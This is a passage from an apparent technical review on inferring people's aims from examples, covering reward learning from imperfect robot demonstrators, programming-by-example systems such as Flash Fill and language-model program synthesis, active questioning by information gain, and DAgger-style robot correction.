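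Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. Suppose one operator is fast but scratches the housings and another is careful but slow. The careful operator scores very badly under rewards that measure only speed, as does the fast one under rewards that measure only scratches. If the limits on how far each operator can be from optimal are tight enough, the method rejects both kinds of reward, even though neither operator is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that varied but imperfect demonstrators can recover the rewards for which the best policy is optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. They also construct datasets on which softmax and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own method becomes as small as desired.

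One of their conditions for a new person to shrink the set gives an idea of the precision involved. It is enough that

$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where $Z$ contains the combinations of situation and action that earlier demonstrators visited, and $\alpha$ is the share of the new person's time spent outside them. With 1,000 combinations and a tenth of the time spent on new ones, the limit must be below 0.0001. This is less extreme than it looks because the method scales all the rewards to add up to 1. If there were 2,000 combinations in total, the average reward would be 0.0005. The set may also shrink when this condition fails.

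The difficulty is that someone has to set $\epsilon_k$, the limit on how much reward an operator loses, before anyone knows the reward. The method discards the true reward if the limit is too low and keeps nearly every candidate if it is too high. A factory supervisor may know that one operator is better than another, but that ranking doesn't provide a limit. A reward that is equal for everything also stays in the set however many operators are added, because no operator can lose reward under it. Kim and colleagues therefore add further rules for choosing a useful reward from the set.

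### Learning from tasks whose reward is known

Another way to learn how people turn aims into behaviour is to watch them when their aim is already known. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on many such tasks. For each task, the network receives recorded behaviour and a separate sample of situations labelled with their true rewards. It learns to predict a situation's reward from the behaviour by minimising the squared error. For a new task, it needs only recorded behaviour, without reward labels. A separate learning program then trains a robot to maximise the predicted reward.

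This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the labels supply information that behaviour lacks. If people in the training tasks always reach to the left of what they want, the network can learn to place the goal to the right of where they reach. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the predicted reward approaches the average of the rewards plausible given the behaviour. Planning with that average gives the best expected result.

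The tests used simulated robot arms, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations of each and 10,000 labelled situations per task. The score is the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that the trained robot closed. In one test the robot had to pick up an object and place it, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. The method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. Behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods scored zero or less.

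A harder kind of demonstration circled a point that was not the goal. For reaching a position, the method scored 0.93, against 0.96 with the true reward. With only 80 training tasks and 100 labels per task, the score fell to 0.50, and for picking and placing it fell to 0.02. Some failures occurred because the labelled situations did not cover everything the robot might try. The robot then went to places where the predicted reward was wrongly high.

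The demonstrators in these tests were programs with deliberately simple faults, so the results show that the method can undo a consistent distortion, but not that it can interpret people. The method also needs rewards for the training tasks, which supervisors in this setting do not provide. A factory could get some rewards from practice exercises that are easy to score, such as touching marked points with the arm. The guarantee would then cover real work only if operators steered the same way there, and people may well move more cautiously when handling an expensive housing.

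## Finding a program that fits a user's examples

Like robot operators, spreadsheet users don't explain their aims, but a computer can check a guess about a spreadsheet user's aim more directly. It runs a candidate program on each row the user has filled in and compares the output with what she typed. If she makes no typing errors, this check doesn't require a theory of how people choose. But many programs usually pass the check, and the computer then has to pick one.

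In the notation used earlier, the user has a function $f$ in mind and supplies pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$. The computer must find a program $g$ for which

$$g(x_j) = y_j \ \text{ for } j = 1, \ldots, n, \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for the other rows.}$$

The computer can test only the equations on the left, because $f$ exists only in the user's head.

### One name, four programs

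Suppose the user types "A. Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace". At least four programs fit this example, and each produces a different output for "Mary Ann Evans".

| Program | "Ada Lovelace" | "Grace Hopper" | "Mary Ann Evans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First initial, then the last word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | M. Evans |
| First initial, then the second word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | M. Ann |
| The fixed text "A. ", then the last word | A. Lovelace | A. Hopper | A. Evans |
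| The fixed text "A. Lovelace" | A. Lovelace | A. Lovelace | A. Lovelace |

The version space is the set of candidate programs that fit all the pairs so far. If these four are the only candidates, they all remain in the version space after the user's first pair. Adding the "G. Hopper" pair removes the two programs with a fixed "A". After that, no two-word name can separate the last-word program from the second-word program, but the "M. Evans" pair does. A pair is useful to the extent that the remaining programs produce different outputs for its input, and a system can choose good questions to ask the user in the same way.

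No finite number of pairs removes the ambiguity. If a program fits all of them, we can add a line that returns "banana", or any other text, only for a particular row the user has not filled in, and the new program will fit the pairs just as well. The pairs alone therefore give no reason to choose one output over another for a new row, so a computer that fills in the row must be relying on some preference among programs.

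Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Gulwani describes a user on an Excel help forum who wanted to extract phone numbers from long lines of text. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first square bracket, which failed on a line without one. The expert's next program looked for the first hyphen and failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The user was happy with a third program, which searched for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. A program that required digits, or numbers starting with 865, would have given the same results in her spreadsheet, so the choice between these programs could matter to her only when she added new data.

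### How Flash Fill stores thousands of programs

A program in Gulwani's language, the one behind Flash Fill, joins pieces together, and each piece is fixed text, a stretch copied from the input, or a loop that produces several such pieces. In this language the last-word program is

`Concatenate(SubStr(v, CPos(0), CPos(1)), ConstStr(". "), SubStr2(v, AlphTok, -1))`

where `v` is the input. The `SubStr` part copies the first character, and the `SubStr2` part copies the last unbroken run of letters. The second-word program has 2 in place of −1.

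The language can also describe a piece of text by what surrounds it. In one of Gulwani's examples, a user wants to extract the quantity from product descriptions such as "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ". Describing "3.6 OZ" itself is hard, but specifying that it starts just before the first number and runs to the end of the description is easy.

Patterns in the language can require one or more characters of a given kind, such as digits or capital letters, but they cannot offer alternatives such as "a digit or a dash". Gulwani left out alternatives so that the algorithm could efficiently list every pattern that matches at a given place. Conditionals at the top of a program partly make up for this. The last-word program needs them when the column contains titles and suffixes, because it turns "Dr. Eran Yahav" into "D. Yahav" and "Bill Gates, Sr." into "B. Sr". Gulwani gives a program that handles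 both by taking the initial of the first word that has no full stop after it. For the surname, it takes the word before a comma, or the last word if there is no comma.

Even this small language contains far too many programs to list, so the algorithm stores them as a graph. The output "A. Lovelace" has 11 characters, which gives 12 positions before, between and after them. The algorithm draws an arrow from each position to every later one, making 66 arrows. Each arrow stands for a piece of the output, such as "A" or "Lovelace", and has a list of the expressions that would produce it. Each route along the arrows from start to finish is one way of cutting the output into pieces, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes.

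Each program consists of a route and one expression from each arrow on it. The number of programs along a route is therefore the product of the number of expressions on its arrows, while the storage needed grows only with their sum. If every arrow carried just two expressions, the graph would hold 132 expressions and represent $2 \times 3^{10} = 118{,}098$ programs. In practice, some arrows carry only one because the input contains no full stop to copy, and others carry many more because the same position can be described in several ways. For example, the start of "Lovelace" is also the fifth character, the place after the space and the start of the second word. The algorithm keeps separate lists for where a copied stretch starts and where it ends, so ten descriptions of each represent 100 ways to copy the same stretch.

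When the user types "M. Evans" beside "Mary Ann Evans", the algorithm builds a graph for that pair too and intersects the two graphs. It matches arrows from one with arrows from the other and keeps only the expressions that appear on both:

- For "A" and "M", copying the first character works in both rows. The fixed texts "A" and "M" each work in only one, so they disappear.
- For the full stop and space, the fixed text works in both rows.
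- For "Lovelace" and "Evans", copying the last word works in both. Copying the second word disappears, because it would give "Ann".

The combined graph represents the programs that fit both pairs without using conditionals, and the algorithm doesn't have to list them one by one. If no route remains, the algorithm sorts the pairs into groups and looks for a condition that tells the groups apart. For example, Gulwani shows a column of dates in which the month comes first if the date contains slashes, second if it contains dots and last if it contains hyphens. Each round took less than a tenth of a second on average, and users typically needed one to four rounds.

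### The preference the user never stated

Suppose a designer regards the last-word program as the most plausible of the four, with a prior probability of 0.5, and gives the others 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 in the order of the table. If the user makes no mistakes, the probability of a program $g$ in the version space $V$ is

$$p(g \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(g)}{\sum_{h \in V} p(h)}.$$

"Ada Lovelace" doesn't change the probabilities, since all four programs fit. "Grace Hopper" raises the last-word program to 62.5% and the second-word program to 37.5%. Their ratio is still five to three, as it was before the user typed anything, and more two-word names would not change it. If the next row is "Mary Ann Evans", the spreadsheet shows "M. Evans" because the designer judged the last-word program more likely before seeing any examples.

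Flash Fill's prior comes from its language, which gives zero probability to any program it cannot express, and from its ranking, which prefers simpler programs. The designers have to decide what counts as simple. If they count pieces, the simplest program for "A. Lovelace" is the one that always outputs that fixed text, because it has only one piece. Users almost never want that program, so a useful ranking has to prefer text copied from the input to fixed text, even when this makes the program longer.

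Preferring the simpler program doesn't help choose between extracting the last word and extracting the second word, because the two programs differ only in the number that gives the word's position, −1 or 2. A designer who ranks −1 above 2 is choosing to skip middle names. This is probably right for names, but in a column of addresses such as "12 Station Road", a user who wants "Station" needs the second word.

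### Letting a language model write the candidates

A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, so nobody has to design a special language first. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024), the model receives the input-output pairs and writes $K$ programs. A computer runs each program on the inputs, discards any that get an output wrong, and picks one of the rest at random.

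This works even if the model is usually wrong. If each attempt has a probability $q$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct program among $K$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^K.$$

With $q = 0.01$, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500. Li and Ellis's model almost never produced a correct program on the first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem on their graphics chip, whereas Flash Fill answers almost instantly.

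Models without special training did poorly, so Li and Ellis trained one further on examples of the task. There was no large collection of programs paired with sample inputs and outputs. They started with a small set, 40 problems in one experiment, and had a language model write many new programs and inputs in the same style. Running the programs supplied the outputs. The training then raised the probability of each program given its pairs,

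$$\max_\theta \ \log q_\theta(g \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n).$$

The small starting set acts as the prior here, because it determines what kinds of program the model learns to write. Picking at random from the programs that fit the user's examples favors those the model writes more often. If it writes five last-word programs for every three second-word programs, "Mary Ann Evans" becomes "M. Evans" in 62.5% of runs and "M. Ann" in the others.

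In Li and Ellis's tests on text editing, the version of Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel for Mac solved 33% of the problems, and a fine-tuned model with 33 billion parameters solved 82%. A problem counted as solved only if the chosen program was right on every held-out example. The model wrote no correct program for 12% of the problems. For another 6%, a third of its failures, it wrote a correct program but picked a different one that also fit the given examples.

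Some new abilities are possible because Python can express more programs. Given pairs such as "NY" and "New York", the model wrote a program containing a table of American states, including ones the user had not mentioned. Flash Fill's 2011 language cannot produce "Alabama" from "AL" unless the user types that pair. A model could also use what it learned about surnames in training to keep "van Gogh" together, where the last-word program would return "V. Gogh".

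A fine-tuned model works better on problems similar to those it was trained on. When Li and Ellis trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on problems from the benchmark they tested it on, it solved 76% of a separate subset. When they trained it on a different and generally easier collection, it solved 59%. They narrowed the gap by letting the model attempt unfamiliar problems, adding the programs that worked to its starting set, and training it again. This method requires a supply of unfamiliar problems and helps only if the model can already solve some of them.

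In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) try to get the advantages of a small language without designing one. Their system learns a set of basic instructions from input-output pairs alone. One network turns the pairs into a sequence of instructions, and another carries out the instructions one at a time. For a new task, the system adjusts the sequence by gradient descent until it produces the correct output for each example input.

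In one test, the system was trained on shifting a list of numbers by one to five places, then tested on shifts of six to ten. A network that predicted the output directly from the example pairs solved all the short shifts but none of the long ones. The system's first guesses were no better, but Macfarlane and colleagues report strong accuracy after the adjustment step. The designers' preferences still shape the training, which penalises using many different instructions so that the system learns to recombine a few.

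### Hidden functions and rearranged tables

In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by moving from text editing to general programming. They took 1,114 Python functions from existing collections, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition problems, and hid the code. A model started with 10 input-output pairs and could ask for the output on inputs it chose, up to a total of 30 pairs. It could also submit up to two programs for checking. The checker searched for an input on which the submitted program and the hidden function gave different outputs, and returned it if it found one. No checker can determine in general whether two programs always give the same output, so a pass means only that the search found no difference.

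In results from March 2025, the best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, found 52.7% of the functions, and GPT-4o found 28.7%. Those models are long out of date, but the effect of also showing them the function's name, such as "is_palindrome", is of more lasting interest. It raised o3-mini's success rate to 59.5% and GPT-4o's to 37.8%. A name is a short statement of purpose, which a set of pairs lacks, and a clear column header in a spreadsheet might help in the same way. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) therefore uses the version without names to test how well a language model serves as a prior over programs when it has to learn from pairs as they come in.

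Tables raise similar problems on a larger scale, since a user may want to move columns, merge cells or turn a list into a grid. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) gave several language models an input table and the desired output, asked for a function to convert one into the other, and ran the function on new tables. They compared the models with two older systems that search through fixed sets of operations.

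| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prose, a search system from Microsoft | 47.3% |
| Foofah, another search system | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt, with a list of useful operations | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o, several attempts | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o, several attempts, with the list | 82.7% |

These percentages measure the share of correct cells, so they are not comparable with Li and Ellis's figures, which count only fully correct answers. Each search system did well on the problems its own developers had collected and worse on the others. A hybrid that tried a search system first and used the language model when the search failed did better than either alone. Zhang and Park ran each method once, so differences of a few points between the GPT-4o rows may be due to chance.

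Extra attempts made little difference on their own, perhaps because the model tried again only if its function failed to reproduce the example table. It did not try again when the function matched the example but didn't do what the user intended. Zhang and Park found that the models often failed on such ambiguous tasks, including some that a human engineer might have understood.

### Puzzles made to have one answer

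Models have since become much better at finding a rule behind a few pairs. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a solver sees several pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the output grid for a new input. The best entry in a 2025 competition using these puzzles solved 24% of a private set, according to the competition report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the 2026 competition, ARC Prize set a target of 85%, again on private puzzles and with limited computing (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026). Four teams passed it in the results of 4 December, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The leading commercial models score higher still, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

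Some of the best competition entries still write programs and test them against the pairs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-source language model and no internet access. Several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. Unlike in the older method, an answer can therefore be right even if none of the programs produced it. A program is still valuable for a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, because the user can run it on every row and know that it applies the same rule to each.

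Preferring short explanations helps to find the right program, but it isn't enough. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network that looks for the programs that best compress the example pairs. A program does well on this measure if it is short and leaves few errors to correct. The solver also keeps a weighted set of possible answers instead of committing to one. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. This result does not come from brevity alone, because the solver also has built-in pattern-matchers for features that people readily notice.

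High scores on ARC-AGI-2 show that models can find the intended rule when the example pairs are good enough to reveal it. The puzzle designers chose the pairs with one answer in mind, and ARC Prize tested each task on between 2 and 10 people to confirm that people without training could solve the puzzles. A spreadsheet user fills in whichever row comes first and stops when the preview looks right, and nobody has checked whether another person could infer the rule from a row such as "Ada Lovelace".

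A more capable model makes better guesses about such a user. It was presumably trained on many conventions for writing names, and might turn "Mary Ann Evans" into "M. A. Evans", a fifth answer that also fits the original pair and a publisher might well prefer. But if half of all users want "M. Evans" and half want "M. A. Evans", and nothing else in the spreadsheet gives a hint, any model will be wrong half the time. The same difficulty arises with the rewards that fit an operator's recordings, but in the spreadsheet one more well-chosen pair is enough to show which format the user wants.

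### Typing mistakes and real exceptions

All of this assumes that every pair is correct. If the user types "G. Hoper" beside "Grace Hopper", a method that requires a perfect fit discards the right program because of one missing letter. It may then return a worse program, such as one that handles most names normally but has a special condition for that row. A program with enough conditions can fit any set of pairs, including pairs that contain mistakes.

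Gulwani's system can instead accept a program that fits most of the pairs and report the odd one as a likely mistake. To decide when this is sensible, one has to compare how plausible the mistake is with how plausible the exception is. Suppose a user drops that particular letter once in 1,000 entries, and a designer considers a program with a special rule for that row 100,000 times less plausible than the same program without it. The other pairs fit both programs equally well, so the odds in favour of a typing mistake are about

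$$\frac{1 \times 0.001}{0.00001 \times 1} = 100 \text{ to } 1.$$

The answer depends on what the user typed. Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot, so a user might enter "G. Eliot" on purpose. A user who meant to type "M. Evans" is very unlikely to enter that by accident. If it happened once in a trillion entries, the same calculation would favour a deliberate exception by ten million to one. A system that treats every mismatch alike would report both entries as mistakes.

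A deliberate exception may itself be an example of a rule. The user might want pen names for every author in the column, so that "Samuel Clemens" becomes "M. Twain", or only for the author in this row.

### Edits that show what to change but not when

When a user corrects existing text, the system has to learn which items to change as well as how to change them. The program it learns has the form "when condition $c$ holds, apply change $e$, and otherwise leave the text alone". One edited item shows that $c$ holds there and gives an example of $e$. If there are 99 other items, $c$ could pick out any of $2^{99}$ combinations of them, about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Halbert's user who deleted two files also left the condition unspecified.

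*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with instructors who check AI-written feedback on students' programs. An instructor might delete a sentence that gives away the solution. The deletion is easy to copy, but the instructor may want it for every student, only for beginners, or only when the student has nearly solved the exercise.

The researchers first watched 10 people with programming and teaching experience make 178 such decisions. In about 70% of them, the person worked with the student's program as well as the feedback message, so a rule based only on the message's wording would often miss the reason for an edit. When an instructor sends a message unchanged, that is some evidence that the rule does not apply to it, but the evidence is weak if the instructor has not looked at the student's program. In the remaining 30% of decisions, there was no sign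 that the instructor had looked at it.

Tang and colleagues' system, ValiAssist, infers a when–then rule from an edit and shows it to the instructor, who can correct the condition, apply the rule to other students' work and look at the results. The conditions concern meaning, such as whether a message points out the student's main mistake, so a language model has to judge whether each one holds. ValiAssist therefore cannot run an exact test, as Flash Fill can on a pair of strings.

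Sixteen instructors used both ValiAssist and a version in which they worked with criteria in ordinary language. With ValiAssist, the feedback met 91% of the instructors' own criteria, and instructors accurately corrected faulty criteria 77% of the time, compared with 57% and 32% for the other version. These figures measure agreement with what the instructors had decided they wanted, not whether students learned more.

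The instructors repeatedly applied a criterion, checked its effect on new submissions and changed it. Some of them were probably discovering the criterion as they went, like the spreadsheet user who decides what to do about middle names only when she reaches one.

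## Getting more information from the supervisor

When an instructor tries a rule on new submissions and then edits it, the system gets information that her first edit did not contain. Other learners can also get more information after the initial examples. A spreadsheet program can prompt its user about a particular row, an operator can correct a robot while it works, and both the user and the operator can choose examples with the learner in mind. All of this takes the supervisor's time, so it matters how much the system learns from it.

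### Which row to ask about

Suppose the spreadsheet user has typed "A. Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace", which fits all four of the name programs in the previous section, and is willing to fill in one more row. Information theory measures the computer's uncertainty about the program $g$ by its entropy, in bits:

$$H(g) = -\sum_g p(g) \log_2 p(g).$$

If the four programs are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. The expected information gain of asking about an input $x$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer $y$:

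$$\text{gain}(x) = H(g) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, H(g \mid x, y).$$

For "Mary Ann Evans" the programs give four different outputs, so any answer leaves one program and no uncertainty. The gain is $2 - 0 = 2$ bits. For "Bob Dylan", the last-word and second-word programs both give "B. Dylan". There is a 50% chance of that answer, which would leave two programs and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is

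$$2 - \left(\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac14 \times 0\right) = 1.5 \text{ bits}.$$

"Alan Turing" is a poor choice, because three of the programs return "A. Turing". Its gain is only 0.81 bits.

A program always gives the same output for the same input, so the gain equals the entropy of the predicted answer. The best question is therefore the one whose answer the computer is least able to predict, which depends on the prior. With the designer's probabilities from the previous section (0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05), asking about "Mary Ann Evans" gains 1.65 bits and asking about "Bob Dylan" only 0.88, because the two programs that agree about Bob Dylan have a combined probability of 80%.

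### Letting a language model supply the candidates

Python has far too many programs to list and weigh in this way. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Robin Chan and Ryan Cotterell use a language model as the prior and work with a sample of what it writes:

1. A language model writes 64 plausible inputs for the task. These are the possible questions.
2. The language model under test receives the known input-output pairs and writes 64 programs. The computer discards any that contradict a pair.
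3. The computer puts programs that give the same outputs on all 64 inputs into one group, and adds up each group's share of the probability. Agreement on these inputs has to stand in for agreement on every input.
4. The computer calculates the expected gain for each input and asks for the output of the best one.
5. It removes the programs that contradict the answer. If too few remain, the language model writes more, and the computer weights them so that they still reflect the original prior.
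6. Once one group holds more than half of the probability, the computer returns a program from it. Otherwise it asks again.

The number of questions has a limit that depends on how much each answer is sure to reveal. If the most likely answer has probability $m$, every possible answer provides at least $-\log_2 m$ bits. "Bob Dylan" guarantees 1 bit, for example. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest guarantee among the questions asked, and let $p$, at most one half, be the right group's initial share. Then the number of questions is at most

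$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma} \log_2 \frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

No answer eliminates the right group, and each answer multiplies its share by at least $2^\gamma$. If its share starts at 1% and each answer is guaranteed to provide at least 1 bit, six questions are enough to raise it to at least 64%, since $0.01 \times 2^6 = 0.64$. The procedure can still settle on a wrong group, but only if that group started with a larger share than the right one and matches every answer.

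Chan and Cotterell tested the procedure on the hidden Python functions of CodeARC, using six fairly small language models. They compared it with a baseline in which the same model chose its own questions and decided when to stop. The table shows results for runs that began with one pair. Its last column, calculated from their breakdown of the runs, covers only the runs in which one group passed the halfway mark.

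| Language model | Accuracy, choosing its own questions | Accuracy, with the procedure | Settled runs that ended on a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | about 33% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | about 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | about 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | about 48% |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | about 28% |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | about 29% |

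The largest improvement was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B when it started with 10 pairs. The largest saving was 10.5 pairs, for Qwen2.5-7B when it started with one. Ministral-8B did worse with the procedure.

A run settled only when one group of programs had more than half the share, so if the prior were accurate, more than half of the settled runs would have ended on the right program. This didn't happen for any of the six models. Some of the shortfall arises because the final check also looked for differences on inputs outside the 64. But every model was also overconfident, in that the group with the largest share was right far less often than its share implied, so many runs stopped before a question had exposed the mistake. In another 13–49% of runs, depending on the model, none of the programs the model wrote fitted all the answers.

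The choice of question mattered less than the theory might suggest. Asking about random inputs used about one more pair per run and changed accuracy by at most six points. Much of the benefit came from writing many programs and comparing them. With Olmo3-7B, a program picked from the largest initial group without asking any questions was right 15.9% of the time, which accounts for more than half of the model's improvement in the table.

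### Questions that people can answer

CodeARC's hidden functions always return the correct output, but people often make mistakes when they fill in outputs by hand. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose asking multiple-choice questions about what the program should do. In their example, Alice blurs every face except her own in one photo. A program that blurs everyone but Alice would produce the same result, but so would one that blurs everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde.

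The tool Socrates looks for a simple condition under which many pairs of candidate programs behave differently. It works out what each program would do under that condition, merges the results into at most four groups of similar size, and has a language model phrase the choice in English. For example, Alice might read about an imaginary photo of herself with a smiling dark-haired person and an unsmiling blonde, and choose who should stay unblurred. If the largest group holds a fraction $m$ of the candidates, any answer removes at least $1 - m$ of them. With four equal groups, any answer removes three quarters.

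With a simulated user who always answered correctly, Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks. Earlier methods, which ask for the output on a particular input, found it in 76–86% of the tasks they were tried on. Most of their failures occurred because they compared programs only on a fixed list of inputs, and the remaining candidates could still differ on other inputs. Barnaby and colleagues ensured that the right program was among the initial candidates, so the perfect score measures how well Socrates tells candidates apart but not how well a system finds them.

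Eighteen computer science students then tried both kinds of question. They answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, taking 48 seconds on average, and 64.1% of the questions that asked for an output, taking 56 seconds on average. The gap in accuracy was small for tables (94% versus 87%) and large for finding images (92% versus 58%).

The wrong outputs show how easily people make mistakes. One student, counting the messages each address had sent and received, wrote 2 where the table contained 3. Another overlooked a partly hidden bicycle in the background of a photo. A third left out an object that had no ID, while the reference program kept it and entered "null". This counted as a mistake because the researchers had chosen the program in advance. A real user might want to leave such objects out, and then the same answer would be correct and informative.

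Even the better figure is a problem when a task takes several questions, because one wrong answer eliminates the intended program. Socrates needed about four questions per task. If mistakes were independent, a person would get all four multiple-choice answers right 61% of the time, and all four outputs right only 17% of the time. A practical system would therefore need to let people change an answer, or treat each answer as evidence that could be wrong.

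### Correcting a robot where it goes wrong

For a robot, the most useful question is often what to do in a situation that its own mistakes have produced. The operator's recordings seldom contain such situations, which is why small errors can compound. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues designed to collect the missing answers:

1. The operator records some attempts, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
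2. The robot runs this policy while a computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The operator labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The computer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the designer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

If the first policy lets the arm drift three centimetres to the left of the fixture, the second round of data contains images from that position and the instruction to move right. The second policy may then recover from the drift but make a different mistake later, which the third round can cover. Keeping the old data prevents a new policy from forgetting how to handle earlier situations.

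Early policies can be bad enough to wander into situations that no later policy would meet. To limit this, the operator can control some of the steps. In round $i$ the robot follows

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\, \pi_H + (1 - \beta_i)\, \hat\pi_i,$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the latest trained policy and $\beta_i$ is the probability that the operator chooses the action. The simplest version sets $\beta$ to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, and Ross and colleagues found that this often worked best. In their tests, on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

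Let $\epsilon_N$ be the error of the policy that best fits the operator's labels over all $N$ rounds. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most about $uT\epsilon_N$. Here $T$ is the length of the task, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the operator then takes over. This is the smaller of the two bounds for behaviour cloning. DAgger has this bound because it measures errors in situations that the policies themselves reach.

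The guarantee is weak when $\epsilon_N$ is high, and more rounds won't lower $\epsilon_N$ enough if the operator's labels depend on something the cameras can't see, like the hidden block. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks.

DAgger requires a lot of work from the operator. Labelling the 600 situations in a 30-second attempt takes 20 minutes at two seconds each. The operator could instead move the joystick while watching the robot, with the computer recording the commands but not sending them to the arm. This is quicker but unnatural, because people steer by seeing what their last movement did, and here their movements don't affect the arm. The theory's $uT$ rounds would also be impractical for most tasks, since 500 steps could mean hundreds of rounds. Adding noise during ordinary demonstrations avoids the repeated labelling.

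### Taking over only when needed

In a more practical variant, the operator watches the robot work and takes control only when something is about to go wrong. The operator steers the arm back on course, the computer records the correction, and the robot resumes. A five-second takeover adds 100 rows of data, all from a situation the policy could not handle. The operator also feels the arm respond, so their commands are more likely to be the ones they would normally give.

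The saving comes from leaving most of the attempt unlabelled, which makes the data harder to interpret. An operator who does nothing for 25 seconds may approve of the robot's movements or may think them clumsy but harmless. The moments just before a takeover are probably the worst in the attempt, so training should not treat the robot's actions there as good examples. DAgger's guarantee does not directly apply, because it relies on a label for every situation the policy reaches.

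The timing of a takeover also depends on the operator. A cautious operator intervenes when the arm is still far from the post and supplies many easy corrections, while a relaxed one waits for a near miss. Takeovers reveal how much error the operator will tolerate, an aspect of their aim that smooth recordings do not show. To use this information, a learner would need a separate model of when each operator steps in.

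### Telling operators how they did

Operators can also supply better data if they find out promptly what was wrong with the last recording. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Siemens that gives written feedback after each attempt. They tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which the operator steers with hand movements and a headset.

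One AI model looks at images from the attempt every 2.5 seconds and estimates which part of the task is under way and how far it has progressed. Other software measures how often the commands come close to their limits, how jerky the motion is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how long the robot stands still. It compares these measurements with thresholds from an expert's recordings. A second AI model then combines the findings into advice about what went wrong, when, and what to change. In one successful handover, the measurements showed that both arms had stretched almost to their limits.

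On 100 recorded attempts, 28 of which were failures, the system caught 24 of the failures and wrongly flagged two successes as failures. After an attempt of about 50 seconds, feedback took 43 seconds, or 20 seconds if the analysis began while the robot was still moving. A human expert was faster, at 15 seconds, but the system doesn't require an expert to sit beside each operator.

Three novices took part in a pilot study, with 30 attempts per task. On the task of handing an object from one arm to the other, the person who received feedback succeeded in 87% of attempts, and the two without feedback succeeded in 67% and 53%. This is weak evidence, partly because the sample is small. An attempt counted as a success if it contained three errors or fewer, and the system that gave the advice also identified the errors, so the person with feedback may simply have learned to avoid what the system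 counted as errors. Narayanan and colleagues did not train any policies on the recordings.

A system that marks operators against an expert's recordings may discourage some useful movements. For example, an operator who stops and leans the robot over to find a hidden block could lose marks for standing still, unless the expert did the same in the recordings. Cleaner demonstrations also contain fewer recoveries from mistakes. Operators could supply these separately, by taking over from the robot or by demonstrating with added noise.

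### Showing and doing

People who know someone is learning from them behave differently from people who are just doing a job. Mark Ho and colleagues showed this in 2016 with 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes the experiment and reuses its data. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, worth two cents each, and each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions.

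In one condition, participants were asked only to earn points. In the other, they were also told that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours, and sometimes looped repeatedly over safe tiles. The loops earned no points on the grid, but they helped the learner work out which colours were safe.

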